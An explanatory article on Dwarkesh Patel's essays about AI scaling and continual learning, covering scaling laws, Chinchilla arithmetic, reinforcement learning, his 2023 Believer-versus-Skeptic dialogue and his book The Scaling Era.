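# Dwarkesh Patel's essays on AI scaling and continual learning

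## Patel, his essays and the concepts they rely on

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he conducts long interviews with AI researchers, historians, economists and others. *Time* magazine put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI. Since 2023 he has also published essays on how soon artificial intelligence will do the work that people now do. Over three years of these essays, he has tried to work out what a competent human worker has that current AI systems lack, and whether the methods that produced these systems will also supply it. He has changed his mind along the way.

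Patel does not build AI systems, and he says so in his essays. Near the end of *Will scaling work?* (2023), he says that his "day job is as a podcaster" and that confidentiality or lack of time keeps better-placed people from writing such a post. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he writes "I'm not an AI researcher" before disagreeing with two researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work, though his definition varies between essays.) In November 2026, a reader asked whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. He replied in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that he did use AI every day, but that whether he had a real job was "debatable".

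Much of Patel's evidence comes from talking to people inside the AI labs. For *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a September episode, he brought together three researchers he knew so that he could hear what was happening at the frontier. Readers cannot check this evidence, and some of the people who supply it have money at stake. A sceptical character in his 2023 essay makes that complaint, dismissing the "vibes" of people with an emotional or financial interest in the technology. Patel also reasoned that, because the labs publish so little, whatever he does not know would probably bring his forecast dates closer. He has commercial ties too. He disclosed an angel investment in the chip startup MatX in the notes to a May 2026 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the podcast's autumn 2026 episodes carried advertising for Grok Bot, an AI agent from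 SpaceX.

His other source is his own work. By his estimate, he had spent more than a hundred hours by June 2025 trying to get language models to help produce the podcast, and the trouble he had with them made him more cautious in his forecasts.

### The texts

Patel wrote two essays between his June 2025 argument and his later change of view. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* discusses how labs train models in particular skills, and *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026) is about future models that learn while in use. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) explains why he now expects superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030. The book *The Scaling Era*, which he wrote with Gavin Leech and discussed on the show Limitless, is part of the same series.

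Three shorter pieces address the same question. One, from November 2025, concerns reinforcement learning, a training method explained below. *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) compares how much data models and people need. The third, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, reports an experiment Patel did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Patel says he spent between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 on computing for it.

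| Date | Text | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2023 | *Will scaling work?* | A debate between two invented characters on whether larger training runs will lead to AGI |
| 2025 | *The Scaling Era* | An oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, drawn from his interviews |
| 2 June 2025 | *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* | Models cannot replace employees until they learn on the job |
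| 17 November 2025 | *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought* | How little information reinforcement learning yields |
| 2 December 2025 | *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* | Why labs train so many skills in advance if a human-like learner is near |
| 8 June 2026 | *The sample efficiency black hole* | How much more data models need than people |
| 7 August 2026 | *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* | Effects on regulation, safety and business once models learn from use |
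| 2026 (by November) | *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Whether data or model design did more to improve pretraining |
| 13 November 2026 | *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* | The case for superintelligence by 2030 |
| 24 November 2026 | *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* | Answers to readers, with his general manager Max Farrens |

Patel has also written about related subjects, including fully automated firms (January 2025) and the price of computing power (August 2026).

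### How a language model is made

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very long list of numbers and a program that uses them to continue a text. The numbers are called weights, or parameters. They start out random, and training adjusts them.

The first stage is pretraining. The training program feeds the model a passage from an enormous collection of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The lower the probability it gave the actual next token, the larger the error, which researchers call the loss. The program then shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, and a good deal of reasoning through these small changes.

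Researchers measure the size of such a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common approximation, which Patel and Han use, is C = 6ND, where C is the computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text plausibly but does not reliably carry out tasks, so the labs add reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. When a computer can do the grading, for instance by running a program's tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

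Reinforcement learning works only if the model already succeeds occasionally. The optimistic character in Patel's 2023 essay imagines a model that completes a 500-line programming task once in a hundred tries. Rewarding that success raises the rate to ten in a hundred and later to ninety, and the lab can then move on to thousand-line tasks. The drawback is that the simplest kind of reinforcement learning provides feedback only once per attempt, whereas pretraining provides a correction at every token. Patel pointed out in June 2025 that an AI working on a two-hour computer task must finish the two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly. Patel and Han still credit reinforcement learning with many of the gains of the last two years.

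The company then deploys the model, fixing its weights and running copies of it for all customers. Processing a user's messages doesn't change the weights. The company may later use some of those conversations to train a successor, but the deployed model stays the same.

### What a scaling law predicts

Scaling means improving models by giving them more computation, data and parameters. Labs have been willing to spend billions on it largely because, in pretraining, the return follows a regular curve. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, and the usual form is a power law:

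L = E + A / C^α

L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. More computation can bring the loss closer to E but not below it, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of training runs.

If α is 0.05, a round figure chosen for illustration, a lab needs (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, times as much computation to cut the removable part of the loss by 10 per cent. A second 10 per cent cut multiplies the computation by about 8.2 again, to 68 times the original amount, and a third brings it to about 556 times. Halving the removable loss takes 2²⁰, or roughly a million, times the original computation. This is why Patel remarked in December 2025 that a power law "is as weak as exponential growth is strong".

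Although the curve is weak, it has been dependable, so a lab can fit it to small training runs and predict how a larger one will perform. OpenAI reported that it had predicted the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from test models that used up to 10,000 times less computation, a result that Patel's optimist cites.

Scaling also requires more text as computation grows. Under Chinchilla scaling, a rule named after a DeepMind model, the most efficient way to use a larger computing budget is to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in computation calls for ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text. Labs now often depart from the rule by training smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards. Patel and Han estimate that frontier models are up to 100 times "overtrained" by the Chinchilla standard, which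 further increases the need for data.

Each scaling curve applies to a particular training recipe, and a better recipe reaches the same performance with less computation. Patel and Han tried to find out where the improvements had come from. They chose a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, while Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was already expecting frontier runs of 10²⁷ FLOP in a comment on Patel's June 2025 essay. The relative gains from data and design may be quite different in runs a hundred million times larger, and Patel and Han say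 that many design improvements matter mainly because they make very large runs possible.

The scaling law predicts a model's loss, or prediction error, not how useful the model is for a job. Loss can fall steadily while a model's abilities change suddenly or unevenly. The pretraining curve also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, for which Patel wrote in December 2025 that there was no well-fitted public trend.

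### Where the learning stops

A model with fixed weights can still learn during a conversation, which researchers call in-context learning. It learns from the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at once, including the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. This takes a handful of examples and happens within minutes. Patel describes writing an essay with a model passage by passage. The model's first suggestions were bad, so he rewrote a paragraph himself. After he showed it the result, its suggestions for the next paragraph started to be good.

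A model loses what it learned during a session when the session ends, because it adapted only to the text in its context window and its weights did not change. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Many products save notes or a summary and load them into the next session, but whatever the summary leaves out is still lost. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

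Continual learning would close this gap. Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues, in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, define it broadly as "the ability to acquire, retain, and refine knowledge over time". Patel means something more demanding. His example is a newly hired video editor who after six months knows Patel's preferences, the channel and what the audience responds to, without anyone having designed a training course.

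Current models meet that example's two requirements separately. The editor retains knowledge, as a model does from pretraining, and acquires it from few examples, as a model does within its context window. Pretraining needs far too much data to serve as on-the-job learning. In his June 2026 essay, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. He calls the difference close to a million-fold, which is the upper end of his range; at ten trillion tokens it would be 50,000-fold. He also argues that more parameters would not help much, since by the Chinchilla formula even infinitely many would cut the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. One reader fairly objected that loss is the wrong measure, because a modest fall in it might let a model learn a new task much faster, and the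 formula cannot show whether that is so.

Simply continuing to train a neural network on each day's work can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the weight changes from learning new material damage what the network learned earlier. In a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan presented tests of whether a model's ability to recognise its current task from context could help direct these changes to the right weights.

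Patel made this complaint before he used the term "continual learning". In an appendix to the 2023 essay, his sceptic says that a child who learns that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, while a model with no astronomy in its training could not do the same from a single copy of Copernicus. The main worry then was whether there would be enough data to keep scaling. By June 2025 Patel was calling the lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem", and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with him on the podcast some months later, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

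People who agree on the problem still disagree about how to solve it. In his comment on the June 2025 essay, Greenblatt argued that people on the job also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. He held that models are just worse at judging their own work and at learning from each attempt. Both abilities are improving. If he is right, models already have some of the missing ability, and more of the same kind of research should deliver the rest. Patel saw no obvious way to fit continuous learning into models of the current kind. By November 2026 he expected automated AI research to solve the problem anyway, but models still had it. He said GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

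## The 2023 dialogue: would larger training runs be enough?

Patel published *Will scaling work?* on the Dwarkesh Podcast website on 26 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. In it, two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic, argue about whether ever larger language models will lead to AGI, here meaning roughly AI that can automate most cognitive labour, including building better AI. Patel thought a model would reach AGI if its loss fell to the scaling law's lower limit, the E in the formula above. The characters disagree about whether any lab can get near that limit and whether a falling loss is a sign of intelligence at all. Patel sided with Believer, at odds of 70 to 30.

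### The data shortage

The Skeptic expects the labs to run out of high-quality text within a year. The Skeptic says a model that can write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP of training. That is nine orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) more computation than the largest models of 2023 had used, and it would require five OOMs, or 100,000 times, more data than the labs seemed to have. The Skeptic suspects that people hear "5 OOMs" as "five times" and assume a couple of doublings in efficiency will be enough. Images and video, repeated passes over the same text and better algorithms would each help, but they are mostly one-off gains, while the demand for data grows exponentially.

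Both shortfalls follow from the Chinchilla rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, derived from more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In practice the rule means about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, has exactly that ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives:

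C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

N = √(10³⁵ / 120) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁶ parameters

D = 20N ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁷ tokens

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks training runs, estimates that training Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model of December 2023, took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The same formula gives 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens for that much computation. The paper-writing model would therefore need 2 billion times as much computation (9.3 OOMs) and about 45,000 times as much data (4.7 OOMs). The data gap is half the computation gap in OOMs because the number of tokens grows with the square root of the computation.

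The fixed ratio of 20 is an approximation. In the full Chinchilla formula, parameters and data each contribute their own term to the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant as compute budgets grow only if α and β are equal. Epoch AI uses central values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. With those values, the best number of tokens grows as C to the power 0.55, and the data gap is 5.1 OOMs, still close to the Skeptic's figure.

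A lab short of text could try to compensate with a bigger model. Patel granted in a footnote that this works for a slight shortage but not for one of five orders of magnitude, and the formula supports him. When a compute budget is split optimally, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. Making the model infinitely large removes the parameter term, so the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the loss. The lab could then cut its data by a factor of (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, which is the source of the tenfold limit in Patel's June 2026 essay (recorded as *The data black hole at the center of AI*). A 45,000-fold shortage would still be more than 5,000-fold. Labs have mostly done the opposite, training smaller models on more data. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

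### Where the 10³⁵ came from

The Skeptic's arithmetic is sound, but the number it starts from, 10³⁵, is not very reliable. Patel took it from a graph in Barnett and Besiroglu's *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). They were estimating how much training a model would need before an expert could no longer tell its writing from a person's.

Their method gives the loss a second meaning. E is the unpredictability of the text itself, so L − E, the excess loss, is the model's own error. It is also the average amount of evidence, per token, that a model and not a person wrote the text. A judge who begins at even odds and wants to be 90 per cent sure needs a fixed amount of evidence, and so has to read more text as the excess loss shrinks. Human judges miss clues, which Barnett and Besiroglu allow for with a slowdown factor S. The number of tokens the judge has to read is then about:

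k ≈ S × 1.76 / (L − E)

If k is longer than a scientific paper, the judge finishes the paper without being sure, and Barnett and Besiroglu count the model as competent at writing papers. Epoch AI later put the average paper at 5,600 tokens, and a poll of its staff gave a median slowdown factor, S, of 53. With those values, the excess loss has to fall to 0.017. If judges are sharper and S is only 10, it has to fall to 0.003, which takes about 50,000 times as much computation.

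A modest change in a guess has this effect because loss falls slowly as computation increases. With the exponents above, the excess loss shrinks as C to the power −0.15, so each doubling of the required k multiplies the computation by about 90. The middle 70 per cent of Epoch AI's distribution for S runs from about 10 to 290. Moving from one end to the other changes the answer by more than nine OOMs, as much as the shortfall that worries the Skeptic. Nobody had measured S, though Barnett and Besiroglu described an experiment that would. In 2024 Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, tried other plausible values in Epoch AI's interactive version of the model, and the median date for transformative AI moved decades later. The calculation also extrapolates the Chinchilla formula to the disputed figure, which is eleven OOMs above the roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Chinchilla.

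A worse problem is that the Skeptic turned "at most 10³⁵" into "at least 10³⁵". Barnett and Besiroglu offered their method as an upper bound, because a model whose work nobody can distinguish from an expert's must be about as good as the expert, but a model can be good without passing for human, as Go programs are. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) makes the same point about code: if nobody can tell whether an expert or an AI wrote a repository, that is sufficient but not necessary evidence that the AI can program. Epoch AI thought the bound was probably up to a few orders of magnitude too high and lowered its estimates accordingly. The same correction reduces 10³⁵ to about 10³² and the data shortage from 45,000-fold to under 2,000-fold. When Epoch AI combined the requirements from this framework with trends in spending, chips and algorithms, the model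 gave a median date of 2029 for AI as consequential as the industrial revolution, well before the Believer's 2040, though Epoch AI said this wasn't its considered forecast.

The estimate of 10³⁵ FLOP has proved too high as a minimum. The largest training run Epoch AI knew of in September 2026 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 200 million times less. The labs don't publish everything, but at the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training runs would take about twelve years to grow that much. Solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the open questions in mathematics that carry a million-dollar reward, is a much greater achievement than writing an average scientific paper, yet by November 2026 Patel was crediting GPT-6 with the ability to solve such problems.

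The Skeptic's argument about the supply of text has held up better. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of good internet data made progress in 2025 slower than it would otherwise have been, but that reinforcement learning and other new techniques kept up the overall pace. In 2023 it was still unclear whether anything could make up for such a shortage.

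### Can models make their own training data?

If the text runs out, models have to produce and grade new training material themselves. Patel called this self-play or synthetic data. In the essay's conclusion, he wrote that without it models would never get near the loss floor.

The Skeptic sees two obstacles, grading and computation. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could improve by playing itself because every game has a winner. A new line of reasoning has no final score, and the models of 2023 were bad at finding their own mistakes. The methods people were then trying in mathematics and code would also need computation on top of the nine OOMs, because they explored a tree of possible continuations and ran the model again at each branch. A search with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ paths. The Skeptic says that AlphaGo used a staggering amount of computation on one board game,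 and that the space of possible thoughts is far bigger.

The Believer finds the data objection oddly pessimistic. OpenAI, the Believer argues, had made a "baby-AGI" for 0.03 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue by training a model on text that was largely e-commerce junk to predict the next word, a goal that has little to do with useful work. If the size of the internet is the only remaining obstacle to a human-level mind, then intelligence has turned out to be surprisingly easy to make, and synthetic data will probably work too. Researchers had barely had time to try synthetic data with models as good as GPT-4. Those Patel spoke to were confident about it but wouldn't give details, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told him much the same on the podcast.

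The Believer also proposes a mechanism in the programming example described earlier, where rewarding a model's rare successes raises its success rate from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 and then 90 in 100. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a task has 100 independent steps and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95.5 per cent of the time finishes the task about once in 100 attempts. At 97.7 per cent it finishes about 10 times, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 times. These small gains per step carry over to longer tasks. On a task with 1,000 steps, the 95.5 per cent model would succeed about once in 10²⁰ attempts, while the 99.9 per cent model would succeed more than a third of the time.

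On grading, the Believer replies that a model only needs to be better at judging answers than at producing them, as GPT-4 already seemed to be. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Patel suggests in a footnote that a mediocre judge might even be an advantage. He draws a comparison with a type of image generator in which one network makes pictures and another tries to detect the fakes. If the detector is far too good, the generator gets no usable signal about how to improve. The Believer also sees a precedent in human evolution. Once people had language, they needed better brains to understand what others were saying, and those better brains produced more complicated things to say.

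The Skeptic is unconvinced and says that reinforcement learning had only brought out abilities a model already had, or suppressed unwanted ones, and that nobody had shown it adding new ones. A new type of network wouldn't help either, the Skeptic says, because it would have to improve sample efficiency by more than the switch from LSTMs to transformers did. That switch, from a 1990s design to the one behind today's language models, took more than twenty years. The Skeptic reckons that models had already seen as much data as a person would take in over 20,000 years, and doubts that 2 billion years' worth would be enough if that wasn't.

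The labs got past the grading obstacle by choosing work that has a final score. In RLVR, a test suite or a known answer provides that score, as the result does in a game of Go, and this covers much of mathematics and programming. The obstacle largely remains for other work. In his June 2026 essay, Patel describes data companies advertising for experts to convert old documents into polished Word files, draft securities filings and write market research. By his account, each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers and marking schemes, and the industry that employs them takes in billions of dollars a year. A model trained on this material learns from people's judgement rather than teaching itself.

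The computation required turned out to be large but feasible. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many complete attempts at the same task, and training favours those that beat the group's average. Patel puts the number at hundreds to thousands of attempts per task. That is far more than the one or two times a student does a textbook exercise, but far fewer than a search through every possible thought would require.

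The Skeptic's claim that reinforcement learning adds no ability has held up worst. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of the reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months all its gains came from reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, combines many benchmarks into a single index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on that index since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

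Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model sometimes does, so a sceptic could say that all these abilities were already latent in GPT-4o. Patel still stressed this limit in June 2026, as the reason labs need so many worked examples from experts. But calling an ability latent makes no practical difference if, as in the 1,000-step case above, it would appear once in 10²⁰ attempts before training and in every third attempt after it. It is even harder to explain the mathematics of 2026 as stored knowledge, because nobody had written down solutions to the open problems for the models to learn.

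### Had scaling worked even up to 2023?

The Believer points out that performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of computation, so steadily that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's performance from much smaller runs. The Believer therefore bets that performance will keep improving steadily over the next eight, and that the resulting models will be good enough to speed up AI research.

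The Skeptic answers that nobody cares about predicting the next word, since models are already better at it than people and are plainly not more intelligent. The Believer then points out that scores rose with scale on benchmarks such as MMLU and BIG-bench, which are large collections of questions on many subjects. The Skeptic picks some MMLU questions at random, including one about who was president of the United States when Bill Clinton was born. The Skeptic argues that most of them could be answered from the first result of a web search, and that a model trained on the internet ought to be able to answer them.

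In the Skeptic's view, models matched or beat the average person on tests of recall but failed almost entirely on tests that demanded sustained work or unfamiliar abstractions. The Skeptic's main example was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can resolve real problems in existing software projects. GPT-4 resolved 1.7 per cent of them and Claude 2 resolved 4.8 per cent.

Even scores on the recall tests appeared to be levelling off. Gemini Ultra reportedly used almost five times as much computation as GPT-4 but scored nearly the same. The Believer attributes this to Google, which had not yet caught up with OpenAI's methods. He also finds it strange that a limit should lie between mediocre and good reasoning when models had already passed so many supposed limits. For instance, the psychologist Steven Pinker had listed common-sense failures in ChatGPT that were gone in GPT-4 within a month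 or so.

Epoch AI's later estimates weaken the case for a plateau. They put GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Gemini Ultra used about 2.4 times as much, rather than five times. Under the Chinchilla exponents, that increase should cut the excess loss by only about 13 per cent. Differences in how the two companies trained their models could easily hide a gain of that size, and both compute estimates are rough, so the comparison isn't good evidence for either character's position.

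The same dispute returned with later models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers attributed this to xAI lacking its rivals' algorithmic improvements, the same explanation the Believer had given about Google.

The Believer also expected much larger training runs than the labs have carried out. GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation as GPT-3, and the essay assumes later steps of the same size, so a "GPT-6 level" model would take 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. The Believer says this would cost less than one per cent of annual world output, and points out that British railway investment reached 7 per cent of GDP in 1847. The cost estimate was about right. Epoch AI has calculated that $244 billion a year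 for three years, an annual sum equal to the Apollo programme's peak share of the American economy, would buy a run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. That is nearly 6,000 times GPT-4's computation, and the three-year total is about 0.6 per cent of one year's world output. A run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost slightly over one per cent.

Money alone would not have made a 10³⁵ run possible, however, since at those prices it would cost around 5,000 years of world output. The Believer expected better chips and algorithms to supply many of the missing orders of magnitude, and the labs relied on better methods sooner than the essay suggests. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was partly due to commercial pressure, since scaling up the later stages of training further would have taken time OpenAI didn't want to spend. It adds that the whole GPT-5 project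 probably used more computation than GPT-4.5 did, once experiments are included. The largest training run on record, Grok 4's, is about 24 times the size of GPT-4's. Someone who knew in 2023 that the published record would stop there might have expected the models of 2026 to be much weaker than they are.

The SWE-bench scores are now only of historical interest, because programming agents routinely finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Skeptic's distinction between passing tests and holding down a job is still relevant. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on its index, on real tasks from its own office. None met Epoch's standard for employees. In 2023 the Skeptic asked for a benchmark that tests whether a model can "do a job over the course of a month", and a high score on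 existing tests still doesn't show that it can.

### Prediction, compression and understanding

The dispute about benchmarks rests on a disagreement about what a model learns by predicting text. The Believer holds that prediction eventually requires understanding. On this view, a model has to understand the gene-centred view of evolution to continue a passage of *The Selfish Gene*, and the characters' psychology to continue a new short story. The Believer adds that training on code makes a model better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it learns something general from the code.

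The argument relies on a link between prediction and compression. If a model gives the next word a probability of one half, a computer can store that word in one bit. If the probability is 1 in 1,024, the word takes ten bits. Lower loss therefore means a shorter encoding of the whole text, and the Believer thinks the shortest encoding of a physics textbook is a firm grasp of the physics.

The Skeptic accepts that intelligence involves compressing things but denies that the compressed result is intelligent. Einstein was clever because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards made him no cleverer. Plato was not stupid for knowing less biology than a modern reader. The training algorithm does the compressing and the language model is the result, so the model's knowledge is little evidence that it can discover anything itself. A footnote expresses doubt that training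 could ever find a theory like relativity. Training improves a network in small steps, whereas Einstein had to pick the right equations from countless alternatives that were all equally wrong.

This is a good distinction, but the training algorithm doesn't need to do as much as the footnote implies. A trained model can propose an answer, check it, discard it and try something quite different, so it doesn't have to move through a series of slightly less wrong equations. Models have found new results this way in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. This is evidence against the claim that they only hold compressed versions of other people's discoveries, but it doesn't show whether a model learns anything lasting from a discovery it makes.

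The Skeptic cites the reversal curse: GPT-4 could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. A person who understood the first fact would also know the second. Training on "A's mother is B" adjusts a model to produce B after A, but not to produce A after B. Models can usually answer the reversed question when the original sentence is in the context window, so the weakness is more in how training stores facts than in how models reason about them.

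The Believer cites an experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer on records of Othello games. The records were bare sequences of moves such as "E3 D3", with no rules and no mention of a board. The researchers could then work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal state. Patel writes that they read the board from the weights, but the weights stay fixed while a model processes a game, so the position must lie in the temporary values it computes. The result counts against the idea that a model trained to predict the next move learns only a table of common sequences. It is harder to say how far this extends to ordinary text, because Othello's 64 squares and few rules account for every legal sequence of moves, while no description of that size accounts for a short story.

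The Believer grows tired of theory and points out that engineers built steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics, and that chipmakers kept Moore's law going for decades although no law of physics required it. Patel conceded in his conclusion that the theoretical reasons to expect scaling to continue were murky. He gave more weight to the fact that people who believed in scaling had predicted roughly what happened, while nobody who explained GPT-4 as a giant lookup table had.

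### Primate brains and learning from one book

Patel put two further arguments in an appendix because he didn't feel he understood them well enough. One concerns evolution. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. In rodents and insect-eating mammals, larger brains have far fewer neurons than their mass would suggest. To the Believer, this looks like the difference between transformers and LSTMs. In this view, primates happened to evolve a brain design that scaled well, and they lived in conditions that favored extra intelligence. The Believer argues that a chimpanzee's mind surely has worse gaps than the reversal curse, yet a brain about three times larger, with some adjustments, was enough to produce a human mind.

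Neuron counts show that evolution could enlarge the primate brain efficiently, but not that artificial networks will learn as people do once they are big enough. By June 2026 Patel doubted that they would, and concluded that people are probably on "a different scaling curve altogether". He also rejected an argument he had given the Believer in 2023, that evolution had already done the equivalent of pretraining and stored the results in the genome. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, of which only 1 or 2 per cent codes for proteins, while a frontier model takes up terabytes. Patel now thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings and goals for learning, and that each person does the learning from scratch. Even if the genome did explain why models need so much more training to get a basic education, he adds, it wouldn't explain why a fully pretrained model needs hundreds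 of experts to teach it one more skill.

The other argument is about insight. The Believer's hope is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training on them, rather suddenly starts getting new ones right. This resembles a person who knows the facts for a while before seeing how they fit together. The Believer thinks that, with enough scale and variety, training will favour the most general solutions and models will come to learn by insight.

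The Skeptic replies that grokking is orders of magnitude too slow, drawing the comparison with the child and Copernicus. A model needs many examples of an idea in many settings, because each one only nudges its weights. The Skeptic likens insight to going from sea level to the top of Everest in one move, and finds it hard to see how nudges could ever do that.

This objection has held up better than the 10³⁵ figure. Forethought describes the same weakness in the models of 2026, which learned about transformers from millions of blog posts, tutorials and pieces of code that use the idea, and could not have learned it from the original paper alone. Forethought expects this weakness to matter more when AI systems begin to invent techniques, since nobody will have written tutorials about them.

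The context window partly solves this problem. A model can read Copernicus there and answer questions about the sky until the session ends. But the Skeptic had asked for the insight to affect "all relevant future outputs", so the model would have to learn both quickly and permanently. In June 2025 Patel asked the same of an AI employee, which should apply what it learns from corrections to its later work.

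## The Scaling Era: what the book of interviews says about scaling

While Patel was writing his invented debate, he was also asking researchers why scaling works. *The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* collects their answers. His co-author, Gavin Leech, is a machine learning researcher and former head of research at the podcast. The digital edition came out on 25 March 2025, according to *The Scaling Era Book Review* (saahityaedams, 2025), and the printed book reached shops that October, according to American Affairs' *Between Hype and History*. Arena's *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence* puts the cutoff for the book's contents at November 2024, two months after OpenAI released o1 and before the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for training a reasoning model.

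The book contains passages from about twenty interviews, sorted by subject. Its eight chapters cover scaling, evals (tests of ability), the internals of models, safety, inputs such as chips and energy, economic and political impact, a possible intelligence explosion, and timelines. Each chapter opens with an introduction by Patel and Leech, followed by around a dozen excerpts from different guests on the same questions. Some guests, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, run large companies. Others are researchers, or outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Two interviews were new, one with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and one with Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

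Patel and Leech also wrote a primer on machine learning and put definitions and diagrams in the margins, more than 170 by the publisher's count. The references and glossary take up about half the book, by saahityaedams's estimate.

### What the title claims

Patel explained the book's title on Limitless in 2025. Labs had roughly quadrupled the computation in their largest training runs every year for a decade, and he credited this growth with more of AI's progress than any invention. He said it couldn't continue for long because energy, chip factories and money would run short by 2028 or 2030.

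Some people believed in scaling before there was much evidence for it. In 2018 Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued in an internal memo called "Big Blob of Compute" that AGI was mainly a matter of adding computation, provided nobody spoiled the training with bad data or a bad starting point. A year later the computer scientist Richard Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, which the book reprints in its appendix. Sutton observed that in chess, Go and speech recognition, programs that searched or learned with more computation had repeatedly overtaken programs built around researchers' understanding of the task. Some model designs make much better use of extra computation than others, as transformers do compared with LSTMs, so Arena goes too far in taking Sutton to mean that changes to a model's design matter far less than scale.

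Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who also appears in the book, makes an argument similar to Sutton's. His page for the conversation, *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, describes scaling as "the triumph of compute over elegance".

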